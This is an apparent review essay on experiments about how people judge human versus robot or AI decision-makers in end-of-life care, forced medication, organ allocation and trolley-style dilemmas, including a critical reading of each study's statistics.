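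A more basic limitation is that no doctor in the study refused the patient's request. Laakasuo and colleagues had criticised Stuart and Kneer for leaving out the alternative choice, and the same criticism applies here. Without a refusal, we can't tell whether people minded a robot helping someone to die or a robot being in charge at all. People might have rated a robot even worse for keeping a suffocating patient alive against his will.

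### Telling people that the machine is good

People may simply assume that a robot doctor is bad at its job. To test this, Laakasuo and colleagues reused the comatose patient scenario and varied the doctor's reputation. Half of the participants read that the doctor worked with great precision and had abilities that colleagues praised, while the other half read that the doctor kept making mistakes and that colleagues doubted the doctor was up to the job. The doctor was either John, a human physician, or John-Med, a robot, and every participant judged both endings of the scenario.

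A good reputation raised approval of both the human and the robot, with no detectable difference between the two increases. When both were highly competent, the approval gap for switching off the ventilator shrank to 0.15 points (−0.07 to 0.37) and was no longer significant. But a new gap appeared for keeping it on, where people approved of the robot 0.47 points less than of the human (0.24 to 0.71).

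Once people hear that the robot is good at its job, they accept its decision to end treatment almost as readily as a human's. This smaller gap supports the explanation that people object to the robot because they doubt its competence. The new gap for continuing treatment is much harder to explain this way, because a good record should help the robot whichever option it chooses. Perhaps people see a human doctor who continues treatment despite a bleak prognosis as hopeful or humane, but see a highly precise machine that does the same as ignoring its own conclusion. The study wasn't designed to test this.

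People approved less of the robot than of the human overall. Averaged over competent and incompetent doctors, this gap did not detectably depend on the decision (p = 0.57). The overall results therefore look more like general aversion to robots than like the asymmetry effect in the first three studies.

In the sixth study, all 1,097 participants read about a highly competent AI, not a human doctor, switching off the ventilator. For each participant, the researchers randomly set the accuracy of the AI's past predictions between 77% and 97%. They also varied whether it could explain its method. For half of the participants, the AI used a fairly simple method, such as a decision tree, and described how this led to its decision. For the other half, it used a method such as a deep neural network and described why the process was hard to explain.

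An explainable method raised approval by 0.21 points, and each extra percentage point of accuracy raised it by about 0.02 points. Laakasuo and colleagues calculate that about 12 extra percentage points of accuracy would make up for an unexplainable method. This estimate is very rough, because the confidence interval for the effect of accuracy runs from 0.01 to 0.03 points. With that uncertainty alone, the figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 21 percentage points. Explainability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in approval.

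Other evidence suggests that people care more than this about understanding a machine. When Eriksson and colleagues asked Americans how acceptable it is to follow advice from an AI whose reasoning nobody can understand, the average answer was 3.06 out of 7. In an interview study that Laakasuo and colleagues cite, 30 physicians were unwilling to accept an AI's decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

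The kind of explanation may account for some of the difference. The AI in Andy's story explained how its algorithm worked, which is different from justifying why the patient's ventilator should be switched off. Malle and Phillips found that a robot's justifications reduced people's moral criticism but its explanations did not.

The sixth study also can't show whether accuracy or explanation narrows the gap in approval between humans and machines. People might also approve more of an accurate human, as they did of a competent one.

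### Pooling the experiments

Laakasuo and colleagues pooled the results of all their studies except the sixth in an internal meta-analysis. They converted the approval scores to standard deviations and compared cases involving only humans with cases involving a machine.

| Decision | Only humans | Machine involved |
|---|---|---|
| End treatment or life | +0.24 | −0.08 |
| Keep life support on | −0.06 | +0.08 |

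The gap therefore favoured humans by about a third of a standard deviation for ending treatment or life, and slightly favoured machines for keeping life support on. A second analysis also accounted for who supervised the decision and whether the patient was conscious. It again found an interaction between the decision-maker and the decision (−0.14, p = 0.002), along with lower approval of robot deciders in general (−0.18). The asymmetry effect and general aversion are compatible here, since people can dislike machine decisions overall and dislike some of them more than others.

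The pooled results make it less likely that the asymmetry is due to chance, but they come from the same experiments, so they don't independently confirm it. The researchers also used a fixed-effects model, which assumes that every study estimates the same underlying effect, and the results for competent doctors make that assumption doubtful.

Laakasuo and colleagues registered all their studies in advance, but none of their hypotheses held up consistently. They write that they "gave up on formal theory-driven hypothesis testing" and that readers should consider the studies exploratory. They refined the rules for excluding participants as the work went on, but report essentially the same results when they include everyone.

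People approved less of machine involvement in switching off Andy's ventilator in five samples and three languages, so this finding is unlikely to be a fluke. The claims about a conscious patient, competence and explainability are less certain because each rests on one study. No other team seems to have published a replication or a reply by late 2026. A replication with hospital patients and their families would be especially useful, because most of the participants were online volunteers with no stake in the decision.

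### Why switching off might be different

Doubts about a machine's competence explain more when we also consider that switching off life support is irreversible. If a doctor wrongly keeps Andy's ventilator on, someone can still switch it off next month, but if the doctor wrongly switches it off, Andy dies. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people who doubt a machine's prognosis want it to choose the safer option, an idea they credit to an anonymous reviewer.

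Let *p* be the chance that Andy would wake up, *L* the loss if the doctor switches off the ventilator when Andy would have woken, and *C* the loss if the doctor keeps it on and Andy never wakes. The expected loss is *p* × *L* for switching it off and (1 − *p*) × *C* for keeping it on, so switching it off is better only if *p* is less than *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose people think *L* is 19 times as bad as *C*. They should then approve of switching off the ventilator only if Andy's chance of waking is below 5%. When a human doctor says that Andy will probably never wake, they might put his chance at 3% and approve. When a robot says the same, they might trust it less, put the chance at 10% and disapprove. Doubting the robot gives them no reason to object if it leaves the ventilator on.

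This explanation fits the first three studies well, and also the smaller gap for switching off when the robot was competent. It doesn't explain why people objected to the competent robot keeping the ventilator on. It also fits poorly with the case of the patient who asked to die. Nobody in that story expected him to recover, yet people still preferred the human doctor.

Researchers could test the model by asking participants how likely they think Andy is to wake up. If the model is right, participants should give higher figures when the prognosis comes from a robot than when it comes from a human, and the gap in approval should shrink among people who give the same figure in both cases. Describing the machine's errors more precisely would also help. A program that is right 90% of the time could make most of its mistakes by keeping hopeless patients alive or by ending life support for patients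 who would have recovered. The sixth study's single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these.

A less final option, the time-limited trial, would provide another test. In such a trial, doctors agree on the goals of treatment and when to reassess it, then continue it until that time (Vicent, Salguero-Bodes and colleagues, 2026, *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit*). The Amsterdam doctors could choose a one-week trial, but the doctor in Andy's story could not. If irreversibility is behind the gap, people should mind much less when a robot orders a trial than when it switches off the ventilator.

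The story also leaves out what Andy would have wanted, and people care a great deal about a patient's wishes even when no machine is involved. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) gave a nationally representative sample stories about hospitalised older adults who couldn't decide for themselves. A summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients*, reports the results for an 85-year-old with dementia. When the patient's preferences were unknown, 24% of respondents thought the patient's spouse should choose life-extending care. That share was 11% when the patient had preferred comfort care and 68% when the patient had preferred life-extending care.

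Someone who doesn't know Andy's wishes may trust a human doctor more than a robot to find out what he wanted, for instance by talking to his family. Laakasuo and colleagues go further and suggest that withdrawing life support from an unconscious patient violates the patient's autonomy, and that people tolerate this from humans but not from robots. But nothing in the story suggests that Andy wanted to stay alive, so it isn't clear that either doctor overrode his wishes.

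The fourth study also suggests that uncertainty about the patient's wishes does not fully explain the gap between human and robot. In Feltz's research on human doctors, which Laakasuo and colleagues cite, other features of a euthanasia case mattered little once the patient had chosen to die. If that were also true of who carries out the decision, a clear request should have closed the gap, but an average difference of 0.43 points remained.

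The best test would keep Andy in his coma and add an advance directive, a document he had written while healthy to state his wishes. Laakasuo and colleagues propose a similar future study, using a do-not-resuscitate statement or his family's consent. Some groups would read that Andy wanted treatment to stop, and others that he wanted it to continue, so that each doctor could either follow or override his wishes.

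The test would also have practical value, because patients' wishes are often unknown. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports that about a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults can't make their own decisions when key ones are needed. Some researchers therefore want a program to estimate what the patient would have chosen. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed basing this estimate on data about the wider population, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Technical University of Munich, presents a first proof of concept using data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants.

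According to the review *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, supporters hope that such a program would guess patients' wishes more accurately than relatives do and relieve relatives of some of the burden. Critics worry about bias in the data and about dehumanising the decision. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) also warns that people may mistake a program's confidence for ethical authority. The robot in Andy's story based its decision on a prognosis. People might judge it differently if it switched off the ventilator because it predicted that Andy would have wanted that.

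## Diagnosis, forced medication and scarce organs

Unlike the decision about Andy's ventilator, most hospital decisions aim to make somebody better, but they differ in who benefits, whether the patient agrees and whether anyone else loses. A diagnosis usually helps the person who asked for it. Forced medication may help a patient who has refused it. A donated liver saves one patient and leaves another on the waiting list. People object to machines for different reasons in each case, and what reassures them in one may not reassure them in another.

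### Being treated as an average case

In the first of a long series of experiments in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that fewer people took a free stress test when a computer ran it. They proposed that people expect a machine to treat them as an average case and to miss what is different about their bodies or circumstances, a worry they called uniqueness neglect.

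People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, and when the AI only supported a human's decision. The result for other patients is the most informative, since anyone who resisted AI only because they thought it made more mistakes should resist it for other people too.

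Uniqueness neglect may explain why people avoid a machine's diagnosis for themselves, but something else must explain why people who read about Andy approved less of the robot that switched off his ventilator, since they were judging a stranger's care.

Psychologists have also disputed how strong the resistance is. In three of the experiments, participants compared two providers of skin cancer screening, emergency triage or pacemaker surgery. The first provider was always human. The second was a human or a computer, and performed as well as the first, slightly better or much better. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, where anything above 4 meant they preferred the second provider. They favoured a better computer less strongly than a better human, and Longoni and colleagues concluded that people resisted AI even when it outperformed humans.

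Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) pointed out in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* that participants still chose the better computer over the human. When the computer was slightly better, the average answers were 4.64 for screening, 4.75 for triage and 5.25 for surgery. When it was much better, they were 5.97, 5.54 and 5.48. All six averages were statistically significantly above 4.

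Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had meant people resist medical AI when all else is equal, and weigh that resistance against other considerations. On that reading, the two sides barely disagree. People want a reason to choose the machine, and a small advantage in performance is enough. Participants saw both success rates side by side, as in Bigman and Gray's forced choice about surgery, but patients rarely see such a comparison.

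Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) offered a second explanation in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. People often call algorithms black boxes, but a doctor's reasoning is hidden from patients too. In five experiments with 2,699 people, participants overestimated how well they understood human medical decisions. They believed they understood doctors better than algorithms, and this made them less willing to use the algorithms.

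A brief explanation nearly removed the difference. In a conference poster on this research, Cadario (2020) reported that, without an explanation, participants rated their understanding at 5.31 out of 7 for the human and 4.20 for the algorithm. With an explanation, the ratings were 5.79 and 5.71, and the gap in willingness to use the two fell from 0.57 points to 0.01. The team later found that such explanations also worked in real Google advertisements for an app that detects skin cancer.

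The ratings measure how well people *felt* they understood. A few sentences can't teach anyone much about how an algorithm or a dermatologist recognises a melanoma, so the explanation may have added a second illusion of understanding instead of removing the first.

### Using AI without trusting it

When these experiments took place, most participants had to imagine consulting an AI about their health. Many people now do so. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, conducted for the health research organisation KFF, reports that 32% of a representative sample of 1,343 American adults used AI for health information or advice in early 2026. In June, KFF (2026) reported that 29% used AI this way at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.

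Trust is much lower than these figures might suggest. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports that only about a third of recent users strongly or somewhat trusted the accuracy of the advice. KFF found that 77% of the public was concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, yet 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded some of their own. Of those who had, 65% were concerned about its privacy.

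Roughly two in ten users said they turned to a chatbot because they had no time for an appointment, had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider, or were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Younger and lower-income people were more likely to say that they couldn't afford a doctor or had trouble getting care. Longoni and colleagues, by contrast, had usually offered participants a human who was just as available as the machine. For someone who can't get an appointment, the alternative to a chatbot may be no advice at all, so the growth in use doesn't show that the earlier resistance has gone.

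Embarrassment can make patients prefer a machine even when a doctor is available. According to Hospital + Healthcare's *AI in health*, the philosopher Paul Formosa thinks some patients may prefer AI for conditions they expect to be judged for, such as illnesses caused by smoking.

A chatbot's advice also isn't a machine decision, since the user still chooses what to do. The distinction is less clear when nobody else reviews the case. Younger adults were more likely than older ones to take health advice from AI and then not follow up with a doctor.

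Many of the older experiments also assumed that the human and the machine were equally accurate, which is no longer true for difficult diagnoses. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

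This weakens the case for worrying about uniqueness neglect. The AI's lead was larger on the very hard cases, 47 percentage points against 33, and these are presumably the cases where a patient is least like the average. The worry still has some basis, because a patient's circumstances also include what she can afford, what she fears and which side effects she would tolerate. A test of diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure whether the AI takes any of that into account.

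If Pezzo and Beckstead are right, people who saw these figures would mostly choose the AI for a diagnosis. They might still want a doctor to have the final say, as most patients in Busch and colleagues' study did.

### Medicating a patient who refuses

Almost every patient wants a better diagnosis, but *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) examines treatment that the patient doesn't want. In its story, set in 2035, a nurse called Lena looks after a patient in involuntary treatment who refuses a medicine. The chief physician has said that the patient must take it, but Lena knows from experience that the patient could do without it. She either obeys and medicates the patient by force, or disobeys and respects the refusal. In the other version, Lena is a robot, and its information that the medicine isn't indispensable comes from a database.

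Participants rated ten statements about the nurse's actions, such as that they were morally right or that they were inhumane, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 7. The table shows how much more participants approved of a human nurse using force than of a robot nurse doing so.

| Participants | What else the researchers varied | Gap when the nurse used force |
|---|---|---|
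| 135 library visitors | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Nurse's competence | 0.58 (competent), 0.68 (incompetent) |
| 268 library visitors | What happened to the patient | 0.56 (lived), 0.70 (died) |
| 500 people online | Whether a human or an AI gave the order | About 0.72 on average |

(The published figure for the last experiment is 1.44, but the test statistics fit only if that is the sum of the gaps under the human and the AI doctor.)

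Laakasuo and colleagues reported no significant gap between human and robot in any of these experiments when the nurse respected the refusal. But a rough calculation from their statistics for the last experiment suggests that the robot scored about 0.4 points higher than the human, which chance would not easily explain. People may credit a robot for refusing a bad order, as well as penalise one for carrying it out.

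Laakasuo later summarized the research by saying that people allow forced medication by a human but not by a robot. That fits the first experiment, where participants rated the human nurse about the same whichever choice she made. It fits the last experiment less well, because the same kind of calculation suggests that people also preferred the human nurse to respect the refusal, though this preference was weaker than for the robot. The safer conclusion is that consent mattered more when the nurse was a machine.

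#### Competence and the chain of command

To vary competence, the researchers described the nurse either as precise and praised by colleagues or as someone who kept making mistakes. Competent nurses generally got more approval, but the gap for using force hardly changed. For Andy's doctor, a good reputation did shrink the gap for switching off the ventilator. One reason may be that Andy's case depended on a prognosis, which a skilled doctor is more likely to get right, whereas knowing that Lena's patient has said no doesn't require one.

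Participants preferred a competent human nurse to disobey orders, but they approved of an incompetent one 0.35 points more when she obeyed. They made no such exception for the incompetent robot. Perhaps they thought that an incompetent nurse should defer to a doctor's judgement, but that an incompetent robot shouldn't force medicine on anyone.

In the experiment on the chain of command, either a human doctor or an advanced AI gave the order. The gap for using force was about the same in both cases, so people were about as comfortable with the robot obeying a human as obeying an AI. But they approved more of respecting the refusal when the order came from an AI, and they gave their highest approval to a robot nurse that disobeyed an AI doctor.

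People approved less of whatever either kind of nurse had done if the patient died of a sudden illness the next day, although nothing in the story connected the death to the medicine.

The team also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, who heard only the story in which the robot uses force. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot a robot was involved. When the interviewer asked about a human nurse instead, they disagreed with one another. Some thought a human would be worse because she would know that she was violating the patient's wishes. Many others said that a human could at least explain herself or check the order with the doctor, which a 73-year-old woman said would make it "easier".

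This second answer suggests that the objection is partly to a particular kind of machine. The robot in the story doesn't discuss anything, and residents interviewed in 2017 and 2018 had probably never used a machine that could discuss a prescription. Asking a similar group again would be worthwhile now that such machines are common.

#### A refusal without force

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, adapted the story for 524 people, most of them from Brazil and Portugal. In their version, Lena cares for a woman at home who has a physical illness but no cognitive problems and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harms of not taking it. She then says either that she respects the decision or that she doesn't accept it and the patient will have to take the medicine, but she doesn't use force.

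People again preferred the nurse to respect the refusal, with an average acceptance of 5.16 out of 7, compared with 4.54 when the nurse overruled it. But this time they judged the human and the robot alike, although Soares and colleagues had expected the robot to be less acceptable overall. They also found no asymmetry effect. With this many participants, they would probably have detected a gap as large as those in the Finnish experiments.

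The most obvious difference is force, since people may accept a robot that insists but not one that holds a patient down. Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier work by Vanderelst and Willems that is consistent with this. In that work, people's ratings of a care robot depended on whether it repeated a request or forcibly medicated the patient.

Other differences between the stories could matter. The Finnish nurse had to disobey a doctor to respect the refusal, so approval of her choice reflects attitudes to obedience as well as consent. The Portuguese-language story had no such order. It also said that Lena followed medical instructions programmed through an AI system even when she was human, which may have made the human and machine versions of her seem more alike. An experiment that kept one story and varied only the use of force would show whether force explains the difference.

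Soares and colleagues did find that people held the human nurse more responsible than the robot (4.44 against 3.30), whichever choice the nurse made. Equal approval therefore didn't mean that people saw the robot as an equal moral agent. Participants also saw the nurse who respected the refusal as much warmer than the one who overruled it (4.88 against 3.39). But they saw the nurse who overruled it as slightly more competent and trustworthy, so a hospital that programmed a robot to earn trust could end up with one that overrules patients.

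### Who gets the liver

Donated livers are scarce, so every decision to give one to a patient is also a decision not to give it to someone else. Diagnosing a patient or giving them medicine normally takes nothing away from other patients.

Algorithms already do much of the work of allocating organs. Since the early 2000s, transplant units have ranked patients with the MELD score, which uses three blood tests to predict how urgently someone needs a liver. In the UK, the most urgent patients come first. If there are none, the Transplant Benefit Score ranks the others by how much longer they are likely to live with a transplant, using 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. Doctors and transplant committees then consider what such scores miss, but their judgment can also introduce inconsistency and favouritism.

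Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, asked 172 people in the UK about giving AI a larger role in allocating livers. Of these, 69.2% found this use of AI acceptable, while 84.3% accepted AI in medicine generally. Most said it would not make them less likely to donate their own organs, but 10.5% said it would. If even some of them did decide not to donate, the loss of organs could cancel the benefit of a better algorithm.

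Participants expected AI to be more consistent than humans (89%) and less biased (82%), but also to miss the nuances of individual cases (73%) and to dehumanise healthcare (62%). When they divided 100 points among the qualities they wanted in a decision-maker, they gave the most to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and, last, empathy. Yet the fear of dehumanised healthcare predicted opposition to AI better than any other worry in the survey. People may want to know that the committee is dealing with patients and not only with numbers, even if they don't want it to feel sorry for anyone.

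Participants' views on who should get priority for a liver were quite conventional. Most favoured patients who needed one urgently, were likely to survive, would gain more years of life, were younger, or were likely to take their medicine and drink less. Most thought gender, social disadvantage, past or future crime and future contribution to society were irrelevant. Being told that an AI rather than a committee would apply the criteria made very little difference to their views.

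*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports a similar pattern. 92.9% of respondents would prioritise patients with a better predicted chance of survival, and more than three quarters would consider predicted medication use and drinking. Only 24.7% would consider predicted criminality, and 21.2% would consider predicted contribution to society. Respondents seem to accept predictions about a patient's behaviour when the behaviour affects whether the patient will benefit from a liver transplant.

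They agree less about how an AI should learn these priorities. In the British survey, 40.7% preferred training it on past human decisions and 34.9% preferred programming it with explicit objectives. Training avoids an argument about how much each criterion should count, but an AI that learns from past committees' decisions can learn their prejudices.

#### Wanting a human to have the last word

The British participants' support for AI allocation was conditional, as 87.2% agreed that a transplant committee should be able to overrule the AI. In *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*, 92.6% wanted a human professional rather than an AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first, even though respondents thought humans were more likely to make culturally biased decisions.

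The two surveys are closer than they look, because someone can find an AI acceptable and still prefer a doctor. The British researchers asked about AI without offering a human alternative, because they expected a comparison to count against it. American respondents had to choose between the two.

Research outside medicine suggests that people may prefer a decision-maker they consider more biased because they expect a better chance of success with it. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for a job. Participants saw an AI as more impartial than a human manager, but 76.7% chose the human, and on average they thought the human would give them a better chance. One participant complained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm".

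In a second experiment, 369 people chose between an impartial AI and a biased human for decisions about jobs, layoffs, loans and university places. When the bias was in their favour, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% when it was against them. When they didn't know whom the bias favoured, 63% chose the AI.

If patients reason in the same way, their view of a liver algorithm will depend on their own situation. Most survey respondents don't need a transplant and can't know whether a committee would favour them, so an impartial rule should appeal to them. A patient who has just lost a place on the list may come to value a doctor who could make an exception.

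### Comparing diagnosis and allocation directly

In an experiment reported in *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) wrote five scenarios, including diagnosing skin cancer and distributing scarce ventilators. They varied whether a human or an AI decided and whether the result was good or bad for the patient, then measured how respectfully participants felt treated.

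People generally preferred human decision-makers and good results, but the decision-maker mattered more in diagnosis and the result mattered more in allocation. Macquarie University's *How can humans keep their dignity, when handing decisions over to AI?* adds that people were less concerned about AI in allocation. Hospital + Healthcare gives the example of a specialist appointment, where people saw the AI as fair as long as they got the appointment.

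This fits the idea that rivalry between patients changes what people want. A patient seeking a diagnosis has no competitor, so she has little need for impartiality and more need for somebody attentive to her. When patients compete for scarce organs, impartiality protects each of them from the others' advantages, but those who lose still won't welcome the result. Some people also object to the trade-off itself. Formosa and colleagues cite research in which consumers expected AI to pursue the best overall result and objected to the sacrifices this required.

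The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry, because diagnosis and allocation differ in other ways. A diagnosis can be factually wrong, but two careful committees can disagree about who should get a liver without either making a factual mistake. The scenarios also didn't include a patient who refuses treatment.

A single story could test these features separately. In it, a human or a robot would decide whether to give a patient a drug. Some participants would read that the patient wants the drug, and others would read that he refuses it. In half of the stories, another patient would need the same dose. If consent explains the Finnish results, giving the drug to a patient who refuses it should reduce approval of the robot more than approval of the human. If rivalry makes machines more acceptable, the gap in approval between robot and human should shrink when a second patient needs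 the dose.

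## Sacrificing one person to save several, and who is blamed for it

A committee that gives a liver to one patient leaves another waiting, but it doesn't kill anyone. Psychologists have long studied starker choices, in which someone must either kill one person or let several die. The best known is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path.

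Psychologists usually describe sacrificing one person to save several as utilitarian, after the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. They describe refusing to do so as deontological, after theories that give weight to duties and rights.

### Telling a means from a side effect

Both versions trade one life for five, yet people judge pushing the man more harshly than pulling the switch. One reason is that they infer different intentions from what each act was for. Pulling the switch would still have saved the five if the side track had been empty, but the footbridge plan would have failed without the man. He is therefore a means of saving the others, while the death on the side track is a side effect. Catholic moral theologians built the doctrine of double effect on this distinction. It permits some harms that a person foresees but doesn't aim at, and forbids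 the same harms as a means.

Ordinary people seem more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when the death is a side effect than when it is the means of saving them. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, asked 1,008 British residents about several such dilemmas. When the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several patients to a room with one, 70.3% favoured the sacrifice. When it was a means, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding in a cellar, 42.3% did. Smothering a baby is also more direct and more horrible than redirecting gas, so whether the death was intended probably isn't the only reason for the difference.

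*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes what people consider when they assign blame: how bad the harm was, whether the agent caused it, whether the agent meant it and why, and whether the agent could have prevented it. Intention and reasons are awkward to apply to a machine. One person may think a robot that diverts a train has chosen to kill, while another may think it has only run its program.

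### The repair robot in the coal mine

Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and three co-authors put a robot in this position in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015). According to Laakasuo, the asymmetry effect first appeared in this paper. In its story, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees that a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless the repairman or robot diverts it to a side rail, where it will kill a miner working alone.

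Malle and Scheutz later gave 199 people a version in which hitting the single miner slows the train, so his death becomes a means of saving the others. The table shows how many people called each decision morally wrong.

| Role of the death | Decision | Human wrong | Robot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect (2015) | Divert the train | 49% | 13% |
| Side effect (2015) | Do nothing | 15% | 30% |
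| Means (later version) | Divert the train | 39% | 33% |
| Means (later version) | Do nothing | 14% | 18% |

In the 2015 experiment, people more often thought the human was wrong to act and the robot was wrong not to. Yet they gave both more blame for diverting the train than for doing nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100, the human received 60 for diverting it and 12 for doing nothing, while the robot received 40 and 29. Later papers often say people blamed the robot equally for either choice, which slightly oversimplifies the result, but the choice did affect blame much less for the robot than for the human. People also blamed the robot less than the human for diverting the train, so they weren't simply harsher on machines.

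When one person's death was the means of saving the others, people's judgments of the human and the robot no longer differed detectably. They blamed either one about twice as much for diverting the train (41.6) as for doing nothing (21.5). Oddly, the share who thought the robot was wrong to divert the train rose from 13% to 33%, while the share who thought the human was wrong to do so fell.

Malle and Scheutz think the wording of the original story may be responsible, because readers could see the death as either intended or only foreseen. Perhaps they assumed that the human meant to use the miner to slow the train but that the robot, which did the same thing, only foresaw his death. Spelling out the plan would then have removed that difference. But the new version also stressed that the four miners could be saved, which may have affected the answers. And with only about 50 people reading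 each version, a modest gap between human and robot could easily have gone undetected.

Each participant then judged the other agent, and the order mattered. Of those who judged the human first, 14% thought he was wrong to do nothing, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot. Malle and Scheutz speculate that people expect more of a human after thinking about a machine that did nothing.

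The robot's looks also matter. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, reports three follow-up studies in which people again blamed robots more for inaction and humans more for action. According to *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023), that held only for robots that didn't look human, and people judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a person. In Laakasuo's picture experiment, people approved less of a sacrifice, and more of a refusal, when a creepy-looking robot made the decision. The evidence for that pattern was fairly weak (p = 0.03), and the pattern disappeared when he replaced the photographs with simple symbolic faces.

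### Calling off a missile strike

Unlike the robot in the coal mine, the machines in *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, have orders. The paper uses a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*, in which the military is about to fire a missile at terrorists planning a suicide bombing when a child enters the blast zone. The military and legal commanders have approved the strike. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

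In the first of three studies, 26% of participants thought the pilot was wrong to cancel and 15% thought he was wrong to launch. For the two machines, the figures were 20% and 28%. Cancelling instead of launching also raised blame for the pilot by about 14 points more than it did for the machines, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second study, with 549 people, the difference was about 19 points. Both effects were small (d = 0.22 and 0.26).

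People judged a machine more harshly than a human for firing and less harshly for holding fire. Similarly, in the nurse experiments, people approved of a robot that disobeyed an order to use force at least as much as a human who did. Bigman and Gray's missile study did not compare firing with holding fire, because its machine, CompNet, always fired.

When Malle and colleagues asked participants what the decision-maker *should* do, similar shares said that the human (83%), the AI (83%) and the drone (80%) should launch. The researchers therefore think that people accept different justifications from humans and machines, not that they think a machine has less of a duty to fire. A pilot who launches can say that his superiors approved it, while a pilot who cancels has gone against them. People may see a machine as outside the chain of command, so that approval from above neither excuses it for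 launching nor counts against it for cancelling.

The third study tested this by having the pilot check with his commanders, who gave him full authority to decide. The extra blame for cancelling fell from more than 20 points to 8.5, as the explanation predicts, although the change was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The researchers also deleted the word "autonomous" from all but the first mention of the drone. The gap between human and drone was then no longer significant, but that doesn't prove the deletion shrank it.

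A larger problem is that, in the first study, the researchers excluded everyone whose written answers denied that the machine could be a moral agent, for instance by pointing out that it was only programmed. This removed 29% of the people who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. The people who judged the pilot weren't screened this way, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining groups are alike.

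Malle and colleagues reply that most of the excluded people gave the machine little or no blame whether it launched or cancelled, so including them would lower its average blame without changing the comparison between the two. This is a reasonable defence of the asymmetry, but the blame scores still describe only people who thought a machine could deserve blame, which for the drone was about half of the participants.

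### Replications that disagree

Zhang and colleagues gave the classic dilemmas to undergraduates and got a different result. In the trolley version, 195 students blamed an AI program more than a railway worker (44 against 32 points out of 100), and blame did not differ detectably by whether the agent pulled the switch. This looks like a general aversion to AI, although the students didn't rate the AI's behaviour as significantly more wrong or less permissible. In the footbridge version, another 194 students blamed the agent more for pushing the man than for doing nothing (53 against 38), with no detectable difference between the AI and the human.

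Zhang and colleagues suggest that people are too horrified by someone being pushed off a bridge to care who did it, but that the trolley case upsets them less and leaves them free to ask whether an AI should be deciding at all. They acknowledge that this is a guess, since they didn't measure emotion or attention.

The evidence from their third experiment is weak, though they also describe it as consistent with the first two. When 236 students judged both dilemmas, the AI no longer received significantly more blame in the trolley case. The students gave the human 48 points of blame for pulling the switch and 34 for leaving it, and gave the AI 44 for either. This resembles the 2015 coal mine pattern, though here the interaction wasn't significant.

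Reviewers report different findings from *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), in which Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared American and Japanese participants. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that people apply the same norms to humans and robots, because neither the type of agent nor its action affected how wrong participants thought the behaviour was. Sundvall and colleagues cite it as evidence that participants of both nationalities judged a robot more negatively than a human for doing nothing. Both descriptions could be accurate if the second refers to blame, which the paper's title mentions, rather than wrongness.

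### Two drunks and a fisherman

In all these dilemmas except the missile strike, the utilitarian option is to act and the alternative is to do nothing. Someone who faults a robot for letting four miners die may want it to maximise lives saved, or may just see no point in a robot that does nothing. Sundvall and colleagues avoided this problem with a story in which both options are rescues. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three end up in cold water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the two drunk people.

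In the first study, 216 Finnish speakers approved of the robot about one point less on a seven-point scale when it saved the drunks than when it saved the fisherman. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.3 points and not statistically significant. People therefore didn't simply want the robot to save as many lives as possible.

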